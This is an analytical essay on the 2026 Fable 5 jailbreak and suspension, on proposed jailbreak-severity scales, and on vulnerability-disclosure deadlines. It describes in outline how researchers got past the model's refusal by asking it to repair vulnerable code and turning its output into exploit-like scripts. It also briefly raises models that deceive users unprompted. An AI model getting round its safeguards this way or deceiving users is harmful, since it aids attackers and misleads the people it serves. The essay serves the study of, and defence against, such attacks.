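On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

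Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. It promptly notified Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

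It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, but Amazon may have acted on its own initiative.

The Decoder reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of top White House officials on Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national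 security think tank CNAS, described the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

That Sunday, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". By Monday afternoon, about 100 people had signed it, including some from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They argued that the order mostly took a useful tool away from defenders, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same kind of code review.

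The signatories knew the tools well, and some put their professional reputations behind the claim, but most had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence about what other models could do in June 2026, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon had found. Many signatories had also just lost access to a product that people in their field wanted to use.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything, according to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) said Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, and the company made more. On 19 June President Trump said he didn't see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly",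 according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique.

### What each side thought the finding meant

The administration's case comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of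 seriousness" and said the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, presented the order as temporary. In a post quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, he said he hoped Anthropic would fix the "safety issue" and return the model to general release.

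Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the technique identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

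After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic added that Fable 5, besides finding vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was what defenders do every day and should never have led to an export control.

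*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for a way in. A script that tests a repair also has to try the attack the repair should stop, so it is hard to distinguish from an exploit. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that these "proofs of concept" seemed to have alarmed the White House. He said that they help both attackers and defenders, and that only the Mythos versions could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

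Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She was about half right, because by Anthropic's figures the new classifier almost always blocks the technique but also interrupts harmless coding more often.

Much of the disagreement was about what to judge. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the answers Amazon had obtained, and found nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The administration seems to have judged the model behind the safeguards, and treated the answers as a sign of what someone might get from it next. That worry was reasonable, because a technique may be able to do more than one demonstration shows. But more tests were needed to see whether the same technique could reach something only Mythos could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. If the government ran tests of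 its own before the order, it has not published them.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached only into that margin. But its published list of blocked activities puts exploit development in a more serious category, high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 had written one exploit demonstration. So a safeguard probably failed to stop something Anthropic meant it to stop, even though the failure gave attackers nothing new. The bypass Amazon found could therefore be both real, as Amazon said, and nearly harmless, as Anthropic said.

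### What the unpublished report leaves open

Neither Amazon's report nor the evidence behind the order is public. On the day of the order, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it only "believed" was the basis for the government's decision. Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic chose her, and she had signed the open letter, so sceptics have reason to want a second outside expert to read it. Her account of what the researchers did is specific, though, and Anthropic's later account mostly agrees with it.

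Readers of these accounts can't tell how often the technique worked, how much skill the manual steps needed, or how difficult the vulnerabilities were. The researchers used vulnerabilities they already knew about, which made the model's answers easy to check. An attacker would care more about undiscovered vulnerabilities, and success on known ones is only indirect evidence about those. It is also unclear whether the five other companies had seen Amazon's report or had findings of their own.

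Four members of Congress (2026) sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order and who had taken part in them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all of them against one standard, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem. An outsider judging the jailbreak's severity would need much the same information.

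The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that the White House acted after suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Most other accounts, including Anthropic's, attribute the order to Amazon's finding. If officials had evidence of a Chinese intrusion, the order would be easier to understand, but it would be a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

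Some of this secrecy was probably unnecessary, because the vulnerabilities were either already known or planted in test code. Anthropic or Amazon could have published a list of them, without the prompts, and let outsiders check whether weaker models found the same ones. That would have tested Anthropic's main claim at little risk.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

While the controls were still in force, the White House and Anthropic began discussing common benchmarks for judging future jailbreaks. The benchmarks would cover how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposes, and what its practical consequences are (*White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules*, 2026).

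Jailbreak findings have to be judged by how severe they are. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to justify government action, a government could therefore act against every model.

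Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

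| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | A scanner or a weaker model can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different attack tasks does the technique work on? | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
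| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The grader first scores capability gain, also called uplift. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) illustrates the top level, CJS-4, with a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and the bottom level, CJS-0, with a database attack of a kind that common tutorials explain.

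Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at using language models. A jailbreak might need hours of clever prompting and produce something that impresses an expert, or it might work on the first try and produce something useful only to a beginner. If a technique produces many outputs and only some work, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.

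Adding the scores can hide a high score on one axis behind low scores on the others. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might help an expert do severe damage to a single target, while the second is a mild nuisance that is slightly broad, slightly easy to use and slightly known.

The draft allows a grader to raise the level after adding up the scores. A grader can do this if a single output is dangerous by itself, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow and unreliable. A grader can also raise the level if the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine it with other unfixed findings.

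Nobody can lower the level below the provisional one, probably as a precaution against the developer. A company with a launch to protect could always think of reasons why a high level exaggerates the danger, and the rule avoids that argument. An unnecessarily high level also does less harm than a missed catastrophe, at least if the company responds by adding a filter rather than shutting down the model.

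But the rule protects only the total. A developer that wants a low grade can still dispute the scores that go into it, and capability gain is the best one to target. If the developer can show that another tool already provides the same capability, the level is zero. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be level zero. That evidence may well be right, but Anthropic, whose product was offline, was the only party to publish such a comparison.

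The discoverability score creates a different problem because it depends on what the finder does. A jailbreak scores zero while a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once someone posts it. That is a reasonable description of the danger, but it makes a patient finder's report look less urgent than the same jailbreak posted on X, so the developer may give it lower priority. Jeremy Rauch argued in 1999 that the honest finder of a flaw is often not the first to find it. If that holds for jailbreaks, a low discoverability score may understate the risk. It would be safer to score a confidential jailbreak by how long it took to find, and to ignore the finder's promise of silence.

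Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### The same behaviour with a different score

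Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021. In the draft's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could find the vulnerability at the time. The jailbroken model would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the last version, someone does the same thing today. The model behaves the same way, but Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

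A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared the model with. High scores may not last long. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months, so a jailbreak that exposed a unique ability in June could deserve a low score by Christmas.

This gives a sensible answer for Log4Shell, because the tools that made the model's help redundant also let defenders find and repair the vulnerability. It can mislead in other cases. Suppose a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous capability that only one developer's model has. The jailbreak gets a high score. Over the next six months, three rivals release models with the same capability and weaker safeguards. The original jailbreak's score falls to zero, although more people now have access to the dangerous help. Each of the four developers could truthfully say that a jailbreak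 of its own model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the others.

Capability gain, or how much a jailbreak adds to the help attackers can already get, is a good guide to which jailbreak a developer should fix first, since fixing one that adds nothing does little good. But it is a poor guide to how much danger the public is in, because that also depends on the help already available. A government looking at the whole industry would want to know both.

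### Other ways to score a jailbreak

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its author, Ben Hayum, also suggests four axes, but does not score them or add them up. Universality is how many requests a jailbreak works on, within one field or across several. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The assessment would be part of a standing government process for jailbreak incidents, and a higher risk would justify a stronger response, from a patch to cutting off public access.

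An older scoring system comes from 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10. It gives a weight of 25% to the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how well the technique works across different subjects, and 30% to how dangerous its outputs are.

| What the grader judges | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CNAS | 0DIN |
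|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | 30% of the score |
| Range of requests | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across fields | 30% |
| Number of vendors and models affected | No separate axis | No separate axis | 40% |
| Length and autonomy of the task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate term |
| Effort needed to use the technique | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion | No separate term |
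| Ease of obtaining the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | No separate term |

These systems can produce very different ratings from the same facts. 0DIN treats a jailbreak as more severe when it works on more models. A technique that works on every model from all five vendors that 0DIN tests gets the full 4 points for spread, while one that works on only one of ten models, from one of the five vendors, gets 0.65. On the CJS scale, finding that many other models will give the same help is a reason to lower the capability gain, possibly to zero. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 would have made the finding rate as more severe under 0DIN's formula.

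0DIN's score is useful for working out how many companies to warn, while the CJS score is useful for deciding whether a particular model has made attackers more capable. People responding to a real jailbreak would need both pieces of information, and combining them into one number would be a mistake.

Depth may be the most useful part of the CNAS proposal that the CJS draft lacks. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. A model that answers one forbidden question gives an attacker some text to work with, while one that keeps working on a forbidden task for hours may do much of the attack. The CJS axes could reflect this difference indirectly, through capability gain and ease of weaponisation, but a grader who had only seen single answers might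 never think to test longer tasks.

### What software's scoring system teaches

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. CVSS gave vendors, administrators and regulators a shared way to describe how severe a vulnerability is, and AI had no equivalent in June 2026. If Amazon had been able to tell Bessent that its jailbreak was rated CJS-1, he might at least have asked what the scale meant before the government acted.

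People then used CVSS to decide what to fix first, which it does badly. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, points out that the basic score measures severity without considering whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, whether they can reach the affected computer, or how much the owner depends on it. The newsletter cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability within 30 days.

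The CJS draft avoids part of this problem, since discoverability and capability gain both depend on the state of the world outside the model. But it doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's live systems. The second could do immediate damage. Each company would have to adjust the score to allow for this, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

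### Who should do the grading

A developer has the best access to its own model but also an interest in a low severity rating. It can test a reported technique immediately, on versions nobody else has, and it knows which safeguards were running. It also has to consider its customers, its investors and, in Anthropic's case, a possible stock market flotation. The finder often has the opposite interest, because a serious jailbreak brings more money and attention than a minor one.

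The interests of other companies are harder to predict. A rival might want a competitor's jailbreak to get a high grade, but if the same technique works on its own model, that grade would draw official scrutiny to it too. Amazon's report helped take down a product that it had invested in and that its cloud customers used, so commercial spite is not a very convincing motive. Amazon is now helping to write the scale that would grade such reports.

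Officials can have motives as well. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export restrictions on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether national security was really behind the order. According to Kahn, an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and has served on government advisory boards, including one at the Commerce Department. If the administration dismissed her technical opinion because of her politics, a scoring rubric would not have helped much.

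Resilient Cyber argues that developers should not own the scale and favours giving it to an organisation such as OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, whose founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member too. The argument is still good, because a scale that the graded companies can rewrite will not convince people who already distrust them.

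Moving the scale to a neutral organisation wouldn't settle who applies it. CVSS would be little use if every vendor scored its own vulnerabilities and nobody could object. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They can handle secret material, and in the Fable 5 case they had the expertise to reject Anthropic's first fix. Their later verdict is less clear. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary.

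It would be reasonable for a technical body somewhat independent of both the developer and the politicians to test the jailbreak. The body would publish the score on each axis and name the tools it used for comparison, but keep the technique secret. The developer and the finder could then appeal, as they could to the independent panel that Cattell and Ghosh proposed for disputed flaws. This process would have taken longer than the one day between Jassy's call and the order. If a jailbreak were truly dangerous, the developer could restrict the affected use during testing, which is less drastic than shutting out every user.

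### Whether the scale would work for biology

The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity and would need substantial rewriting before it could be used for biological weapons. The first obstacle is measuring capability gain. Anthropic could check Amazon's finding by giving the same code to other models and comparing the results, but a comparable check in biology might require an uplift trial for each model. Without a trial, the grader would be guessing at capability gain, the score that matters most. A low guess might end the scoring altogether, so for biology it would be safer to treat an unknown gain as high.

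The definition of capability gain may also be wrong for this purpose. It gives the top score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, and a lower score to help that is useful only to novices. That is reasonable in hacking, where novices can already download plenty of tools. But biology has few experts and many novices, so a model that brought some novices up to a competent level could add a lot of danger even if it were no use to experts.

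Scoring by breadth would mislead in a similar way. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, because it can do limited damage and the vendor can patch that vulnerability. But a jailbreak that worked for only one pathogen might be enough for a catastrophe, depending on the pathogen. The draft observes that broader techniques are more likely to cover every step of an attack, but someone who can already manage most of the steps may need help with only one.

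The CJS draft bases ease of weaponisation mainly on prompting, but most of the work of making a biological weapon happens away from the computer. A single easy prompt could therefore get a high score even if years of laboratory work remained. The discoverability criterion would apply to biological findings with little change.

The moving baseline is the most worrying part. A score of zero is fair when every scanner can find Log4Shell, because that helps defenders, but nobody gains a defence when several models can help with the same pathogen. If the scale then graded every new jailbreak as informational, developers could justify no longer fixing them just as the danger became widespread. A biological version could instead use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any model gave significant help.

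The CNAS axes adapt more easily because they aren't tied to one field. A grader can take "unlocks" to mean help with hacking or with a pathogen, but the axes give less guidance on how to measure that help. Neither system is much use for grading a model that deceives its users unprompted, because there is no jailbreak to reproduce and no attacker whose abilities have grown. A grader would have to start with other questions, such as how often the model deceives users and whether anyone would notice.

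## Setting the date of publication

After a developer accepts and grades a finding, someone must decide when to publish it. In software, the finder usually sets the publication date when reporting the vulnerability. The vendor has until then to write a fix, and if it wastes that time, it will have to explain to its customers why they are exposed.

Setting the publication date in advance works better than deciding later. A finder with no deadline has to judge every few weeks whether the vendor's latest reason for delay is good enough, and the vendor can guess that a cautious finder will keep waiting. The drawback of a deadline is that the finder must sometimes publish a vulnerability before it is patched. That is worth doing only if deadlines make most vendors release patches faster, or if attackers would probably have found the vulnerability anyway.

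### CERT/CC and Project Zero

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still keeps the 45-day limit announced in CERT/CC (2000), 26 years later, and the limit applies whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC may move the date if attackers are already using the vulnerability, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established technical standard. CERT/CC has the final say only over its own website, so whoever reported the vulnerability can publish it elsewhere at any time.

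Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, including Google's own. Under its 2021 *90+30 policy*, vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team published them that day, unless the vendor was nearly finished and asked for up to 14 more days.

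In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of each report, the vendor and product concerned and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) worried about the "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build products from it have not yet passed it on. Bruce Schneier had long supported full disclosure, but he wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings". Even a notice without technical details gives attackers an idea of where to look.

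The biggest change came on 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish 90 days after reporting a bug, regardless of when the vendor patched it. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. At first, the change helps vendors that patch early. A bug patched on day 10 used to become public on day 40, but now stays private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. But a vendor that patches on day 83 now gets one week before publication instead of 30 days.

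Silvanovich gave AI as the reason. Language models help attackers find vulnerabilities faster and can identify a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet for a month after the patch now protects few people. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed.

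Vendors warned that a sudden change would reveal unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers. They also thought companies might neglect worse bugs to meet Google's deadline, or give up trying to meet it. Judging by Project Zero's own log, these concerns seem reasonable. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 57 reports from that year as closed. Only 19 had been closed within 30 days, and 36 within 60. Six other reports were past the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

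### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Economists have studied this question for about twenty years. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a mathematical model in which an outside body sets the publication date and a vendor then decides when to patch. The vendor pays for only part of the damage from attacks, so it patches later than is best for society as a whole. The outside body can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy. In the model, giving the vendor longer doesn't always produce a better patch.

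Real vendors seem to behave much as the model predicts. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare patching before and after vulnerabilities became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a vulnerability was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the vulnerability was public. Vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source projects were faster than commercial companies.

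This is good evidence that publication makes vendors hurry, but vulnerabilities were not randomly assigned to early publication, so the ones published early may also have been easier to fix. The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work mostly through the threat of publication. The data also predate AI tools that can write patches, and these tools may have made some of the old delays unnecessary.

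Patching a vulnerability can also prompt attacks on it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on secret, published and patched vulnerabilities in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* When a vendor patched a vulnerability that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers evidently learned from the patch what to try on anyone who had not installed it. Silvanovich's worry about patches is therefore old, though attackers now need much less time to turn a patch into an attack.

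### How often two people find the same bug

The case for a short deadline is stronger if somebody else is likely to find the vulnerability soon. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often this happens.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted those that more than one person had reported. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

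For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the think tank RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 secret exploits for vulnerabilities that the vendors had not known about. The exploits stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years. Within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile.

The difference probably comes mostly from the kinds of bugs studied. Many researchers search Chrome and Android with similar tools and report what they find, so duplicates are common. People who stockpile exploits have good reason to prefer bugs that others will miss. Neither study could count attackers who found a bug and kept quiet, so both may understate how often different people find the same bug.

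A simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose other people find the same vulnerability at a constant rate of *r* per day. The chance that nobody has found it after *T* days is e^(−*rT*), so the chance that somebody has found it is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The two rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Days since the report | Chance that someone else has found it, *r* = 0.002 | Chance that someone else has found it, *r* = 0.02 |
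|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 13% |
| 30 | 6% | 45% |
| 45 | 9% | 59% |
| 60 | 11% | 70% |
| 90 | 16% | 83% |

The lower rate is close to the Android figure, since 20% in 90 days is about 0.0025 per day. RAND's figure is far lower, about 0.00016 per day, which would give a 1.4% chance of rediscovery in 90 days. At either rate, a 90-day embargo looks fairly safe. At 0.02 per day, rediscovery usually comes before the embargo ends, although the second finder may be another honest researcher.

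Shortening the deadline helps only if the vendor patches sooner. At the higher rate, a vendor that fixes a bug on day 30 instead of day 60 cuts the chance of rediscovery before the fix from 70% to 45%. If the vendor still takes 60 days, a 30-day deadline makes the details available to every attacker for a month before the fix. This does less harm when rediscovery is common, because someone else may already know about the bug, but it is still much worse for everyone to know than for one person to know.

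A constant rate of rediscovery is also unrealistic. When a company releases a model that is good at finding bugs, thousands of people may use it on the same code in the same week, so rediscoveries could come in bursts. A finder who expects such a release during an embargo would then be wise to shorten the embargo.

Nobody in this debate has published a good measurement of the rediscovery rate since AI became skilled at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no number.

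### Keeping a secret among many vendors

Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a weakness in DNS, the system for looking up website names, led to the classic example of an industry-wide embargo. A computer looking up a website would accept a forged answer if the attacker guessed a reference number from only 65,536 possibilities. Kaminsky found a way to keep guessing without the long waits that usually made the attack impractical. An attacker who succeeded could send a bank's customers to a fake site.

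Many companies made DNS software, and a patch from any one of them might have exposed the others' users. The sixteen people who planned the repair met at Microsoft on 31 March, and the vendors released their patches together on 8 July, 99 days later. They chose a repair that made forged answers harder to guess in general, partly so that the patches wouldn't reveal the attack. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his Black Hat talk in August, which would have given network operators about a month to install the patches. The details came out 13 days after the release, once another researcher had guessed most of the method and a security firm that knew the rest had briefly posted an explanation.

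The people who had agreed to keep the secret kept it for more than three months. Once everyone else knew that there was something to look for, the details came out in less than two weeks. The embargo still achieved its main purpose, because the patches were released before the details.

An embargo in October 2026 covered a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites. The security firm Calif had found the flaw while working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI spent two months coordinating a response with PHP's maintainers, the infrastructure company Cloudflare and others. The security company Wiz independently found both that flaw and a second one, so this was a case of rediscovery. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted patches ready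 at disclosure because current models can write exploits so quickly.

The PHP flaws leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), and accounts differ over who was responsible. The PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early, but Barnes (2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*) found those reports unconvincing. A forum user also admitted to accidentally breaking the embargo, saying they had not known about any restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). There may well have been more than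 one leak.

Lorenc's argument would be reasonable if the reports had been right, since an embargo protects nobody from attackers who already have the exploit. But each company in an embargo can judge alone whether such reports are right, so the most easily alarmed company sets the date for all the others. An embargo agreement could name one person to decide whether evidence of an attack is good enough to publish early.

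PHP also shows what can happen without a deadline. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), one of the two flaws had been known since a security audit in 2024. The maintainers could not agree on a fix because the options risked breaking other people's software, and work stopped and restarted for months. They finished the fix about two months after the AI-assisted review. But in 2024 they had not known that the flaw could let an attacker run code on a website, so a deadline alone might not have been enough.

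A strict 30-day deadline would not have suited this case either. Even if Calif found its flaw on the last day of August, 51 days passed before the patches were due. Publishing on day 30 would have left most of the web exposed.

### More bugs than maintainers can fix

AI developers now have to set disclosure deadlines for other people's software, because their models find so many vulnerabilities in it. Anthropic used to allow 90 days, and its newer limits of 30 and 45 days apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it no longer believes the two assumptions behind the 90-day limit, which were that fixes were made at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same vulnerability.

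Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days before publication. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, a kind of delay that Project Zero has just abandoned.

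A full write-up saves some work for attackers who lack a strong model or don't bother to use one, though Google is right that a capable attacker can work out a bug from its patch. Defenders can use the same details to check whether someone has already attacked them. Which effect is larger probably varies from bug to bug, and neither company has published evidence that settles the question.

They also disagree about whether a bug's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe bug than a mild one. That is true, but a severe bug does more damage if attackers find it, or if the finder publishes it before the patch. Severity is therefore a good reason to fix a bug sooner, but a less convincing reason to publish it sooner.

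OpenAI has no fixed deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the vulnerability, if the vendor doesn't respond or isn't trying hard enough, or if publication is essential to protect its users or the public. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that after the PHP case, the company set out a five-stage response plan in which maintainers decide who learns first.

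| Who sets the date | Details become public without a patch after | If attackers already use the vulnerability | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier or later, case by case | By negotiation |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | Google's separate policy applies | Rarely, as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | Usually 14 days; longer for software that is hard to update |
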